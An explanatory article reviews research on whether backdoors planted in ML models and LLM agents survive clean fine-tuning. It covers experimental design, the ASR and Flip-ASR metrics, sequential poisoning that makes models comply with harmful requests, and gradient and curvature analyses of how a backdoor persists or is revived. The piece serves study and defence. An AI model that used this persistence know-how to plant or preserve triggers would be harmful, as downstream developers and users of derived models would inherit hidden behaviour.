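# Backdoors that survive clean fine-tuning: the poison-then-clean training pipeline

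## Backdoors and models that pass through two hands

A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a machine-learning model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, the trigger. The person who plants the backdoor, the poisoner, chooses both the trigger and the target behaviour, which is the output or action the trigger should produce. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so its users have little reason to suspect a backdoor. Researchers have known since 2017 that backdoors are easy to plant. It is harder to say what happens to a backdoor when a second party, the clean trainer, trains the model further on harmless data, usually without knowing the backdoor is there.

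### One classifier and one trigger

Suppose a developer trains a program to label film reviews positive or negative, using several thousand reviews that people have already labelled. Training adjusts the program until its labels match theirs. Before training, a poisoner inserts the same rare word into some of the negative reviews and changes their labels to positive. The content of these reviews now contradicts their labels, and only the rare word reliably predicts the label. Training therefore produces a classifier that classifies ordinary reviews by their content but labels any review containing the rare word positive, however scathing. The rare word is the trigger, the label "positive" is the target behaviour, and the altered reviews are poisoned data.

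The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines poisoning broadly as an attack during the training stage of a machine-learning system, and uses "model poisoning" for attacks that modify the trained model directly. A poisoner may use either method. Both differ from the better-known attack of altering a single input until an unpoisoned model gets it wrong. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that a trigger works on practically any input the attacker adds it to.

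Ordinary testing does not reveal a backdoor, because the developer's test examples contain no triggers. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, measured this on a classifier of handwritten digits. They built 90 backdoored versions, one for each way the classifier could mistake one digit for another. On clean images, the error rate was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network without a backdoor. On images with the trigger, the backdoor failed at most 0.09% of the time.

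### What training changes

A neural network computes its output from its input by means of a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. The loss is a single number that measures how far the network's outputs lie from the desired ones. Training looks for the weights θ that make the total loss over the training examples as small as possible:

θ* = arg min Σᵢ L(F_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input, yᵢ the desired output, F_θ the network with weights θ, and L the loss on one example. The gradient measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly on its own. A basic training step moves all the weights a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss: θ ← θ − η∇L, where η sets the size of the step. The sum includes only examples in the training data, so training changes the network's response to any other input only as a side effect.

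Language models usually go through several kinds of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of documents. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains it to imitate example outputs, such as good answers or records of completed tasks. Preference training makes it more likely to produce the kind of output that people, or another model, rated as the better of two. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own outputs or actions, receives a reward for each, and becomes more likely to repeat those that scored well. All training after pretraining is called post-training.

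Many developers save money by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a low-rank adapter, a small addition to them. The adapter adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a weight matrix W, and training changes only B and A. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and an adapter of rank 16, that means training about 131,000 numbers instead of nearly 17 million.

### Why models change hands

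Adapting an existing model takes far less computation than pretraining a new one. Gu and colleagues reported in 2017 that training an image network from scratch could take weeks on many processors, while adapting a downloaded one often took a few hours on a single processor. Adapting other people's models has since grown into an industry, with long chains of models derived from one another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) maps 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public platform for sharing them. One language model from IBM had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, some fine-tuned versions and others compressed copies. A backdoor in an early model could reach many users through its descendants if it survived each round of training.

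People who start from someone else's model often cannot inspect what went into it. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, studied downloads from the same platform and found a growing layer of intermediaries who fine-tune, compress and repackage other people's models. As this layer grew, the share of downloads that went to models whose makers disclosed available training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

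Large commercial products follow the pattern too. The coding tool Cursor, since renamed Grok Build, launched a model called Composer 2 in March 2026. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company started from Kimi K2.5, a model with 1.04 trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot, which it chose based on tests of coding knowledge and related skills and on how efficiently the model runs. Cursor then continued pretraining on a large body of mostly code, added a short phase of SFT, and finished with large-scale RL on software tasks. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot welcomed the result and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership. The case shows how much training a company may now build on weights that it did not produce, though nothing in it suggests that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor.

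### Where the poisoner can act

*A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) criticized studies of backdoors in text models for mixing up quite different situations. It proposed sorting attacks by what the poisoner releases: a dataset, a general pretrained model, or a model already fine-tuned for a task. What the poisoner releases determines what they can control and how much clean training the backdoor must survive.

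| What the poisoner releases | What the poisoner controls | What the poisoner lacks | Where clean training comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A dataset | The examples, and often their labels | Knowledge of the model and of how its user will train it | Only if someone trains the resulting model again |
| A pretrained model | The weights and the training that produced them | Knowledge of the later task | The user fine-tunes the model for a task of their own |
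| A finished task model | The weights, the training, and often data for the same or a similar task | Control over what the user does next | The user may deploy the model as it is or fine-tune it on private data |

These situations can overlap. A developer who trains on a poisoned dataset and publishes the result unknowingly releases a backdoored model, and whoever fine-tunes it next is in the same position as someone who downloaded a model directly from the poisoner. A pretrained model is harder to poison than one already trained for a task, because the backdoor must work whatever the later task turns out to be. With a task model, the poisoner can guess the clean trainer's data more closely.

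In all these cases the poisoner eventually loses control of the weights. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ask whether the developer's own clean training removes the inherited behaviour or leaves it active in the product. They study software agents, which are language models that carry out programming tasks by running commands and editing files, but the same question applies to every model that one party trains and another adapts.

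### Two opposite expectations

One reason to expect clean fine-tuning to remove a backdoor is catastrophic forgetting, the well-known tendency of neural networks to forget what they are no longer trained on. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) traces the history of the problem. In 1986 Hinton and colleagues supposed that the effect would be mild, since the many small weight changes needed for a new task might mostly cancel out in their effect on the old one. McCloskey and Cohen in 1989, and Ratcliff in 1990, showed otherwise. They trained simple networks on one set of data and then on another, and even a little of the new training was enough to ruin performance on the old data. This happens because both tasks use the same weights, and training moves those weights to wherever the new loss is lowest, which is probably not where the old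 task needs them. The same network can learn both tasks if their examples alternate, so the forgetting is not due to a lack of capacity. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues, 2013) found that the problem persisted in the deep networks of its time.

A backdoor seems very likely to be forgotten in this way. It is in effect a small extra task, giving the target output when the trigger appears, and the training data used after the handover contains no examples of it.

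A backdoor may survive clean fine-tuning because clean data almost never contains a rare trigger, so fine-tuning on it almost never corrects the model's response to the trigger. In the film-review classifier, no further review would pair the rare word with the label "negative". The backdoor therefore adds nothing to the clean loss, and no gradient works specifically to remove it. Some networks also have neurons that are active only when the trigger is present. Gu and colleagues found groups of these neurons in a backdoored traffic-sign classifier. The gradient for a weight leading out of a neuron is proportional to that neuron's activity, so if the neuron is inactive on every clean example, the clean loss produces no gradient for that weight.

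Neither argument settles the matter. In the forgetting experiments, the networks lost the old tasks even though the new data was unrelated to them and didn't contradict them. A lack of contrary examples therefore protects a backdoor only to the extent that it sits in weights that clean training leaves alone. But how much a network forgets also depends on how it is trained. Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, slowed down learning on the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks, and their networks kept those skills while learning new ones, including a series of Atari games. A clean trainer who takes small steps, or trains only an adapter, also limits how much the model changes. People start from somebody else's model to keep most of what it can do, and the methods that preserve those abilities may also preserve the backdoor.

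Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) join the two lines of thought in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. They treat the backdoor as one task in a sequence and ask what a later task must look like to erase it completely. They conclude that the later task must be aligned with the backdoor task, meaning that it draws on the same features, while staying as independent as possible of the ordinary task that the user wants to keep. Defenders can try to construct training data with this property, but a developer teaching a model to write better code has no reason to produce such data.

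A backdoor can disappear from a model's behaviour and still leave enough in the weights to make it easy to restore. Zhu and colleagues took models that existing defences had apparently cleaned and trained them briefly on data that included a few poisoned examples. In most cases the trigger soon worked again on more than 80% of inputs, whereas the same training mostly failed to implant the trigger in models that had never had a backdoor.

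### From BadNets to an open problem

*BadNets*, which NIST credits as the first backdoor poisoning attack, presented the attack as a threat to the model supply chain and tested whether a backdoor survives clean retraining. Its best-known example was a classifier of US traffic signs that misclassified more than 90% of stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a small sticker. Gu and colleagues then considered a user who downloads such a network and retrains it on only clean images of Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of clean signs correctly but only 61.6% of signs with the trigger. For a network that had never been backdoored, the figures were 72.7% and 70.2%. The backdoor had survived in a weakened form, since the trigger now lowered accuracy by 13 points, whereas before retraining it had caused an error almost every time.

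The backdoor could easily survive this test, however, because the imagined user followed common practice and retrained only the last layers of the network. The earlier layers, which extract visual features, were frozen. They contained the neurons that responded to the trigger, so clean training did not change those neurons. Later attacks, including latent backdoors, also relied on the user leaving much of the network frozen.

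By contrast, Goldblum and colleagues concluded in a 2020 survey that fine-tuning every layer, known as end-to-end fine-tuning, virtually eliminated the backdoor. They listed backdoors that persist after end-to-end fine-tuning first among the open problems for this kind of attack, although other researchers were already poisoning the weights of the language model BERT, aiming to create such backdoors. In *Dormant Backdoor* (2026), Li, Wang and colleagues still describe the belief that clean training removes backdoors as the prevailing view, and they dispute it. Work since the survey has shown that backdoors can survive clean fine-tuning, first in text classifiers and later in large language models and the agents that developers build from them.

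## How the experiment is built and what it measures

In a poison-then-clean experiment, one research team acts as both the poisoner and the unsuspecting user. It plants a backdoor in a model, trains the model on clean data, and then counts how often the trigger still works. The result depends heavily on which inputs the team tests, how many attempts it allows, and what baseline it uses.

### The pipeline step by step

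OpenBackdoor, the open-source toolkit that Cui, Yuan and colleagues released with their 2022 benchmark, runs the whole procedure for text classifiers and includes 12 attacks and five defences. The experimenter starts with a model that has no backdoor, such as BERT, and picks one dataset to poison and another, the target dataset, for the clean training and the final test.

The toolkit splits the attack into two components, a poisoner and a trainer. The poisoner turns some of the examples into poisoned data. The trainer then trains the model on the mixture of poisoned and untouched examples, which produces the released model. The simplest attacks change only the data and use ordinary training. More elaborate attacks also change the training, and the OpenBackdoor *Trainer* documentation describes separate trainers for seven of them.

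Clean fine-tuning comes next, and OpenBackdoor has a "basic clean trainer" for it. According to the toolkit's source code, this trainer updates the weights by ordinary training on labelled examples, in several passes through the data (epochs), and can record the loss on poisoned examples separately. The same trainer handles the poisoned stage of the simplest attacks, with only the data changed.

By default, the trainer checks the model's accuracy after each epoch on a development set, a small group of examples kept out of training, and restores the best-scoring version at the end. If accuracy peaks in the first epoch, the team tests a model that has had only one epoch of clean training, even if training ran for longer. This can affect the result, because that model may have kept more of its backdoor than the final version.

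A claim that a backdoor survived clean fine-tuning means little unless it includes how long the fine-tuning lasted. *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026) points out that fine-tuning trivially removes a backdoor if it goes on long enough, because it eventually amounts to training the model again. The study therefore limits fine-tuning to five epochs, to reflect what a user might realistically do.

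Finally, the experimenter tests the model on examples that neither party trained on, once unchanged and once with the trigger added.

### What the poisoner knows about the clean data

The OpenBackdoor *Usage* guide offers three settings for the poisoner's knowledge. With full data knowledge, the poisoned dataset and the target dataset are the same. With task knowledge, they are different datasets for the same task, such as two collections of film reviews. In the data-free setting, the poisoner has only unlabeled plain text and does not know what task the model will later perform.

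Cui, Yuan and colleagues tested six attacks under task knowledge, using two collections of film reviews. SST-2 has about 7,000 training examples averaging 19 words, and IMDB has 22,500 averaging 232 words. When they poisoned a model on IMDB and cleaned it on SST-2, five attacks still worked on more than 90% of triggered reviews, and the sixth worked on 70%. When they poisoned a model on SST-2 and cleaned it on IMDB, three attacks worked on 10% to 21% of triggered reviews, and the other three worked on 61% to 93%. They concluded that fine-tuning on a larger dataset erases most backdoors planted with a smaller one.

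Review length could also be a reason, along with dataset size. The test reviews in IMDB are twelve times longer than those in SST-2, so a trigger of a word or two makes up a much smaller part of the text. To separate the two effects, the team would have to test the released model on IMDB both before and after cleaning. The same team's results for detecting toxic posts are another reason for some caution about the effect of dataset size. One of the two datasets there is about twice as large as the other, yet all six attacks kept an attack success rate (ASR, the share of triggered inputs on which the backdoor works) above 70% when the cleaning used the larger one. Only one attack collapsed, to an ASR of 4%, and the cleaning in that case used the smaller dataset.

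In the data-free setting, the poisoner does not know the later task and so cannot choose a label for the trigger to produce. Instead, the attack ties each trigger to a fixed internal representation, and the label depends on how the user's fine-tuned classifier maps that representation. The experimenter has to find the target label after clean fine-tuning, by adding the trigger to an input and checking which label the classifier outputs. Cui, Yuan and colleagues tested two publicly released BERT models with such backdoors, NeuBA and POR. Averaged over all triggers, the ASR on SST-2 was 73% for NeuBA and 69% for POR, but it was about 2% or less for both on news topics and on spam. They reported the average because a poisoner could not know in advance which trigger would work best, so reporting only the best would overstate the threat.

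Full data knowledge is the most disputed setting. Several early studies poisoned a model and then cleaned it on the same dataset. Cui, Yuan and colleagues consider this unrealistic, since a user has little reason to train a model again on a dataset it has already learned. In their clean-tuning tests of task models, they always switched to another dataset from the same domain.

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*, Cui, Han and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in language models using SST-2 and then fine-tuned the models on clean SST-2 data. They defend using the same dataset for both steps as the worst case for the attacker, because a suspicious user might well clean a model on exactly the task they care about. They argue that a backdoor is a serious threat if it survives this.

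Fine-tuning on clean examples of the attacked task can be a hard test for ordinary backdoors, because those examples are very close to the triggered inputs. But it may be an easy test for P-Trojan, the attack that Cui, Han and colleagues propose, because P-Trojan makes training on the clean task reinforce the backdoor. A study can avoid this problem by reporting results after training on the attacked task and after training on other tasks. Cui, Han and colleagues do this by following the SST-2 stage with training on mathematics and programming.

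### Controls

A high ASR does not prove that a model has a backdoor, because adding a trigger can change the output of any model. Cui, Yuan and colleagues found that BERT classifiers trained on entirely clean SST-2 data still gave the target label on around 20% of triggered reviews. When they removed every poisoned example before training, the ASR was 12% for inserted rare words but 32% for an attack whose trigger is a particular sentence structure. That attack rewrites the whole review, which may change its meaning, so a classifier that changes its answer may be judging the new text correctly.

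A sound experiment therefore includes a model that never had a backdoor, puts it through the same clean fine-tuning, and tests it on the same triggered inputs. The difference between the two models measures how much of the backdoor is left:

remaining effect = ASR(released model after clean fine-tuning) − ASR(never-poisoned model after the same fine-tuning)

The control matters less when the target behaviour is very unusual, because the ASR then needs almost no correction. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained agents to produce one particular command when the trigger appeared. Models that went through the same pipeline without poison did not produce that command on any prompt.

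The poisoner and the clean trainer also need separate data. If the poisoner trains on the examples that the clean trainer will use, the poisoner has knowledge that a real one would rarely have. Overlap can also remove the backdoor, as Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026) found in image models in *Poison-then-Hide*, when most of the images they had poisoned reappeared in the user's data with their correct labels. In their main experiments, the two parties shared no images.

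For software agents, keeping the data separate takes more care because one programming task can produce many similar records. Zhan and colleagues divided 9,094 recorded attempts at programming tasks into five groups, with no task in more than one. The poisoner's training examples, the clean trainer's 5,000 examples and the test inputs therefore came from different tasks, though they could still share code repositories. Zhan and colleagues also ran a version with partial overlap, which they think could occur in practice.

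If researchers test only the final model, they can't tell whether a trigger fails because clean training removed the backdoor or because the poisoner never planted it properly. For example, Cui, Han and colleagues report that the standard BadNets method produced an ASR of only 46% at release in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, and clean fine-tuning then cut it to zero. Testing after each stage shows both the weak start and the later loss. It also detects backdoors that do nothing at release and become active only after fine-tuning, which is why Jin and colleagues test their models before and after the user's training.

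Finally, the team should repeat the whole pipeline with different random seeds, which set random elements such as the starting weights and the order of the training examples, because a single run could make the backdoor look weak or strong by chance. Hu and colleagues trained three copies of each of their main poisoned models. At 1.7 billion parameters, after all the clean training, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on an average of 51.9% of prompts, but the three copies ranged from 24.4% to 83.5%.

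More test inputs would not have fixed this, since the variation is between the trained models. But using a small number of inputs adds uncertainty of its own. Zhan and colleagues tested each model on 100 triggered inputs, which is reasonable for long agent tasks. If 20 of the 100 set off the backdoor, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 13% to 29%, so a difference of one or two points between two stages could easily be chance.

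### The measures

Five measures appear throughout this research, including the attack success rate (ASR) and the false triggering rate. In the definitions below, x is an ordinary input, x ⊕ δ is the same input with the trigger added, f is the model and t is the target behaviour. The ASR is the share of inputs for which f(x ⊕ δ) = t, and the false triggering rate is the share for which f(x) = t.

| Measure | Inputs | What it counts |
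|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate (ASR) | With the trigger | Share on which the model shows the target behaviour |
| Label flip rate | With the trigger, from classes other than the target | Share that the model assigns to the target class |
| False triggering rate | Without the trigger | Share on which the model shows the target behaviour anyway |
| Clean accuracy | Without the trigger | Share that the model gets right |
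| Persistence ratio | With the trigger, before and after clean fine-tuning | ASR after divided by ASR before |

Researchers do not use these names consistently. Some use label flip rate as another name for ASR, and some reserve "false triggering rate" for inputs that contain only part of a multi-word trigger. For classifiers, the false triggering rate is informative only on inputs that belong to other classes, because the target label is the correct answer for many ordinary inputs.

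A good test of false triggering uses inputs that differ from the triggered ones only in the trigger. Zhan and colleagues pair each of their 100 triggered inputs with the same input without the trigger. Hu and colleagues go further when the trigger is a rare string, replacing it with a harmless identifier. This shows whether the agent responds to that particular string or to any odd string in the same position. Their poisoned models produced the target command in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger.

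Clean accuracy shows whether a user would notice anything wrong and whether a cleaning method has damaged the model. For an agent, the equivalent is the share of tasks it completes. However, *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (2026) argues that overall accuracy does not show how much of its earlier performance a repaired model keeps on each class. With ten equally common classes, a model's accuracy could fall from 100% to 50% on one class while its overall accuracy fell by only five points.

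All these measures require a rule for recognizing the target behaviour. When the model is a classifier, the experimenter only has to compare labels. Hu and colleagues searched each output for the target command. To check whether the matches would work as written, they gave a sample to another language model, which classified 94% to 98% of them as working, depending on the trigger. Target behaviour such as complying with a harmful request is harder to recognize automatically, and some teams read the outputs themselves.

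The ASR also depends on where the trigger appears. In one test, Zhan and colleagues placed it at a random point in the agent's work, as they had in the poisoned training data. In another, they placed it at the earliest possible point. After clean SFT, the same 7-billion-parameter model showed the target behaviour on 20 of 100 inputs with random placement and 2 of 100 with the earliest placement.

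### Two misleading numbers

An attack can have a high persistence ratio even if it works only about half the time. Cui, Han and colleagues tested BadEdit, an attack that changes a model's weights directly instead of training on poisoned data. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, its ASR was 53% at release and 54% after clean fine-tuning on SST-2. The ratio is slightly above one, and they report a persistence of 100%.

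Two attacks can also have the same ratio but very different ASRs after cleaning. On the smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B, the ASR of BadNets fell from 100% to 70%, and that of BadEdit fell from 69% to 48%. Both attacks have a persistence of about 70%, but after cleaning BadNets works on 22 more inputs in every hundred than BadEdit. The ratio is useless for a backdoor that is dormant at release, because it divides by a number close to zero. Reporting the ASR before and after cleaning avoids all these problems.

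The 53% for BadEdit is hard to interpret because Cui, Han and colleagues don't report how often a model without a backdoor produces the target output. They trained such a model through the same stages but report only its accuracy. For the attacks that used poisoned data, the target was a fixed refusal sentence, which an ordinary sentiment classifier would hardly ever produce. But BadEdit kept the setup of its original study. If its target was one of the two sentiment labels, a model with no backdoor could produce it about 50% of the time.

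Jin and colleagues provide a clearer case of the same problem. They tested several attacks, all with the target label "no tumor", on Camelyon17, a set of lymph-node microscope images that a model must classify as "tumor" or "no tumor". One of the attacks was the latent backdoor, which its inventors designed for users who freeze much of the network. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned an entire ResNet50, a common image network, and the latent backdoor still had an ASR of 57%.

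Nearly all of that figure came from images that the model would have labelled "no tumor" even without the trigger. For example, a classifier with no backdoor might be tested on 500 healthy images and 500 tumour images and get 83% of each group right, close to the accuracy of the network in this test. It would label 415 of the healthy images "no tumor" correctly and 85 of the tumour images "no tumor" by mistake. If adding the trigger changed none of these labels, 500 of the 1,000 images would still get the target label, so the ASR would be 50%.

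Jin and colleagues therefore also report a stricter measure, which they call Flip-ASR:

Flip-ASR = (images outside the target class that get the target label only when the trigger is present) ÷ (all images outside the target class)

An image counts as a success only if it shows a tumour and the model labels it "no tumor" with the trigger but not without it. By this measure, the latent backdoor worked on 1.9% of the tumour images. The ordinary ASR was above 50%, even though the trigger had almost no effect.

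The distortion is largest with two classes and shrinks as the number of classes grows. On UC Merced, a set of aerial photographs with many kinds of land use, the latent backdoor had an ordinary ASR of 5.4% and a Flip-ASR of 0.1%. Flip-ASR also has a small bias, because tumour images that the model already mislabels stay in the denominator but cannot count as successes. In the imagined test, a perfect backdoor could reach a Flip-ASR of only 83%.

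### One attempt or many

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same triggered prompt may set off the backdoor on one attempt and not on the next. Hu and colleagues run each prompt 32 times and report two numbers. Pass@1 is the share of all attempts that produce the target behaviour, which estimates the chance that a single attempt succeeds. Pass@32 is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 32 attempts produces the behaviour.

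Pass@1 and Pass@32 can differ widely. With an ordinary-looking file path as the trigger, the 4-billion-parameter agent had a Pass@1 of 50.9% and a Pass@32 of 92.7% after all the clean training. For the 1.7-billion-parameter agent, the figures were 10.9% and 51.9%, which means its backdoor worked in about one attempt in nine, but at least once in 32 attempts on about half of all prompts.

Hu and colleagues prefer Pass@32 because a deployed agent encounters the trigger over many turns and with many users, and the attacker may need only one success. This is a good reason when failed attempts have no consequences for the attacker. Pass@1 is the better guide if the agent will probably encounter the trigger only once, or if a failed attempt could alert somebody.

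Comparing the two numbers also reveals how evenly the backdoor works. If a backdoor has the same chance p of success on every attempt, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With the rare string as its trigger, the larger agent had a Pass@1 of 1.8%. From that, the formula predicts a Pass@32 of about 44%, but Hu and colleagues measured 10.5%. The successes must therefore be concentrated in certain prompts and certain of the three trained copies, while on most prompts all 32 attempts fail. An attacker facing one of those prompts would gain little by trying again.

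The choice of measure limits comparisons between studies. Zhan and colleagues generate one continuation for each input, so their ASR corresponds to Pass@1 and is not comparable with another team's Pass@32. The choice also affects how false triggering is reported within a study. A rate of 0.06% per sample could mean that almost 2% of prompts without the trigger set off the backdoor at least once in 32 attempts.

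### A second poisoner

All these experiments assume that the data used after release is clean. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) drop that assumption in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They poison both the SFT data and the data for the preference training that follows, acting either as one attacker or as two who are unaware of each other. The poisoning is meant to make the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

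Their study includes ordinary poison-then-clean runs for comparison. When they poisoned only the SFT data, clean preference training brought the ASR close to zero at every model size they tested, up to 8 billion parameters. This held for both preference training methods they used, DPO and PPO. DPO trains the model directly on pairs of better and worse answers, while PPO is a form of RL that first trains a separate reward model on such pairs.

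In the PPO pipeline, poisoning the preference data had little effect on its own, but poisoning both the SFT and preference data produced a strong backdoor in all but the smallest model. With DPO, poisoning the preference data alone was effective, with an ASR of 92.8%. Splitting the same budget between the two datasets raised this to 100%. The budget is the sum of the percentages poisoned in two different datasets, so this result does not show that the split attack needs fewer poisoned examples.

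Sanderson and colleagues use the term "single-attacker illusion" for cases where an attack on one stage looks harmless when researchers test it alone but still contributes to a successful attack across several stages. Their two-stage results do not quite establish their other conclusion, that clean preference training deactivates the first backdoor without eliminating it. In the successful runs, poisoned preference training replaced the clean training, so the backdoor never had to survive a clean stage.

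A three-stage run comes closer to testing the claim. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned the SFT data, applied clean DPO, and then trained with PPO on poisoned preferences. The clean DPO stage had suppressed the backdoor so far that the later poison could not reactivate it. Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, revived backdoors after a defence, so a low ASR after clean training can correspond to quite different amounts of backdoor left in the weights.

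## Why clean fine-tuning weakens a backdoor

Many backdoors lose much of their ASR during clean fine-tuning, even though clean data never directly corrects the model's response to the trigger. The loss is a side effect of what the model learns from the clean examples. A short calculation shows when this side effect weakens a backdoor and when it strengthens one.

### Shared weights

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2025) studies how training a model on one example changes its predictions on another. The size of the change depends partly on how similarly the model processes the two examples. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) measures this similarity with gradients. Two examples are similar if the weight changes that affect the output on one also affect the output on the other.

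By this measure, a triggered input is probably close to many clean ones. A scathing film review with a rare trigger word added is still mostly a negative review, and the classifier processes it with largely the same weights. When clean fine-tuning makes the classifier more confident that scathing reviews are negative, it also pushes the triggered review towards "negative". The trigger word still pushes towards "positive", but it is now less likely to outweigh the rest of the review.

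A language model represents each word or word fragment by a list of numbers, its embedding, which it looks up whenever the word appears in the input. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) argued that fine-tuning would barely change the embeddings of rare trigger words, because their gradients are likely to be close to zero. They expected fine-tuning to overwrite the backdoor if the trigger was a common word.

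However, later layers turn the trigger's embedding into the target label, and every clean example can change those layers. Clean fine-tuning can therefore stop the trigger from producing the target label even if it leaves the embedding unchanged. Cui and colleagues describe this as clean gradients diluting or overwriting the link between trigger and response.

Triggers are rare in clean data, which gives a backdoor limited protection from clean fine-tuning. A backdoor that also fires without its trigger loses that protection. While testing which parts of their attack were necessary, Zhan and colleagues produced two agents that showed the target behaviour on 99% and 87% of trigger-free inputs. The clean examples contradicted this behaviour, and the attack success rate fell to zero during the first pass through the clean data. The clean and backdoor gradients also conflicted in both agents,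 so false triggering may not have been the only cause of the drop.

### One clean training step

Let L_b be the backdoor loss, the model's average loss on triggered inputs with the target behaviour as the desired output. A low L_b means the trigger works reliably. Let L_c be the clean trainer's loss, with gradient g_c. One basic step of clean training changes the weights from θ to θ − ηg_c, where η is the learning rate.

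A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a point from its slope and curvature at that point. Applied to the backdoor loss, it gives

L_b(θ − ηg_c) ≈ L_b(θ) − η g_b·g_c + ½η² g_cᵀHg_c

Here g_b is the gradient of the backdoor loss, and H is the Hessian of that loss, a matrix that describes how quickly the gradient changes as the weights change.

L_b(θ) is the backdoor loss before the step. The poisoner determines it, and the lower it is, the further it can rise before the target behaviour stops being the model's most likely output.

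The inner product g_b·g_c multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. A small clean step lowers the backdoor loss if the inner product is positive and raises it if the inner product is negative. Kurita and colleagues derived this part of the formula in 2020 and used it to design RIPPLe, a poisoning method that penalizes negative inner products.

The last part depends on how sharply the backdoor loss curves along the path of the clean step. *BadCLIP++* (2026), which presents an attack on models that link images and text, bounds this part by ½κη²‖g_c‖², where κ is the largest curvature in any direction and ‖g_c‖ is the length of the clean gradient.

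Suppose the poisoner trains the backdoor until its loss reaches a minimum. At that point g_b is zero, so the inner product is zero whatever the clean data contains. Only the curvature term remains, and it cannot be negative at a minimum. In this approximation, a clean step can therefore only raise the backdoor loss or leave it unchanged.

A poisoner usually trains on a mixture of poisoned and clean examples, though, and so minimises the sum of two losses. At the minimum, the two gradients cancel out, so they point in opposite directions. If the clean trainer's data resembles the poisoner's clean examples, g_c will point roughly the same way as the poisoner's clean gradient, and therefore against g_b. The inner product is then negative, so clean fine-tuning at first lowers the clean loss and raises the backdoor loss.

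### An example with two weights

As an illustration, imagine a backdoor that depends on only two weights. Its loss is at a minimum of nearly zero, with a curvature of 100 for the first weight and 1 for the second. The clean gradient is (1, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1, so one clean step moves each weight by 0.1. The backdoor loss rises by

½ × (100 × 0.1² + 1 × 0.1²) = 0.505

If both curvatures were 1, the same step would raise the loss by only 0.01. The loss for a language model or classifier is usually the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the desired output, so a loss of 0.505 corresponds to a probability of about 60% for the target behaviour, and a loss of 0.01 to about 99%.

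Sharp curvature weakens a backdoor only if clean training moves the weights in the sharp direction. With a clean gradient of (0, 1.41), the step would be just as long but change only the second weight. The sharp backdoor's loss would then rise by 0.01 instead of 0.505.

The table adds three cases in which the backdoor loss is not at its minimum, so the inner product also matters. In every case, the clean gradient is (1, 1) and the learning rate is 0.1.

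| Curvatures | Backdoor gradient | Change from inner product | Change from curvature | Total change in backdoor loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | +0.505 | +0.505 |
| 1 and 1 | (0, 0) | 0 | +0.01 | +0.01 |
| 1 and 1 | (−0.5, −0.5) | +0.1 | +0.01 | +0.11 |
| 1 and 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.1 | +0.01 | −0.09 |
| 100 and 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | −0.1 | +0.505 | +0.405 |

When both curvatures are 1, the sign of the inner product determines whether the step weakens or strengthens the backdoor. A backdoor gradient of (−0.5, −0.5) has a negative inner product with the clean gradient, so the step weakens the backdoor. With (0.5, 0.5) the inner product is positive, and the clean trainer unknowingly strengthens the backdoor. The inner product is also positive in the last row, but the curvature is so high that the step overshoots and the backdoor loss rises.

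A smaller learning rate seems to solve this problem for the poisoner, because the effect of curvature shrinks with the square of η, while the effect of the inner product shrinks only in proportion to η. At a learning rate of 0.01, the total change in the last row would be about −0.005, which slightly strengthens the backdoor. *BadCLIP++* uses this difference in scaling to argue that clean fine-tuning does not reduce the ASR if the gradients are aligned and the learning rate is small enough.

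But fine-tuning takes many steps, and small steps in the same direction add up. Suppose the clean gradient stays at (1, 1) for the sharp backdoor in the first row. The first step at a learning rate of 0.01 raises the backdoor loss by only 0.005. It also moves the weights off the minimum, so the backdoor gradient becomes (−1, −0.01) and its inner product with the clean gradient is −1.01. From the second step on, the inner product also contributes to the rise in backdoor loss. After ten steps the weights are exactly where one step at a learning rate of 0.1 would have taken them, and the loss has risen by the same 0.505, because the rise depends on how far the weights have moved and in which directions.

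### Backdoor strength and gradient compatibility

Zhan and colleagues used the expansion without its curvature term to explain why some backdoors in software agents survive SFT better than others. They defined two quantities that can be measured on the released model before clean training starts:

S = −log(L_b + ε)

C = g_b·g_c / ‖g_b‖

S is the backdoor's strength, and ε is a tiny constant that keeps the logarithm finite. C, the gradient compatibility, is the part of the clean gradient that lies along the backdoor gradient. A small clean step should reinforce the backdoor if C is positive and erode it if C is negative.

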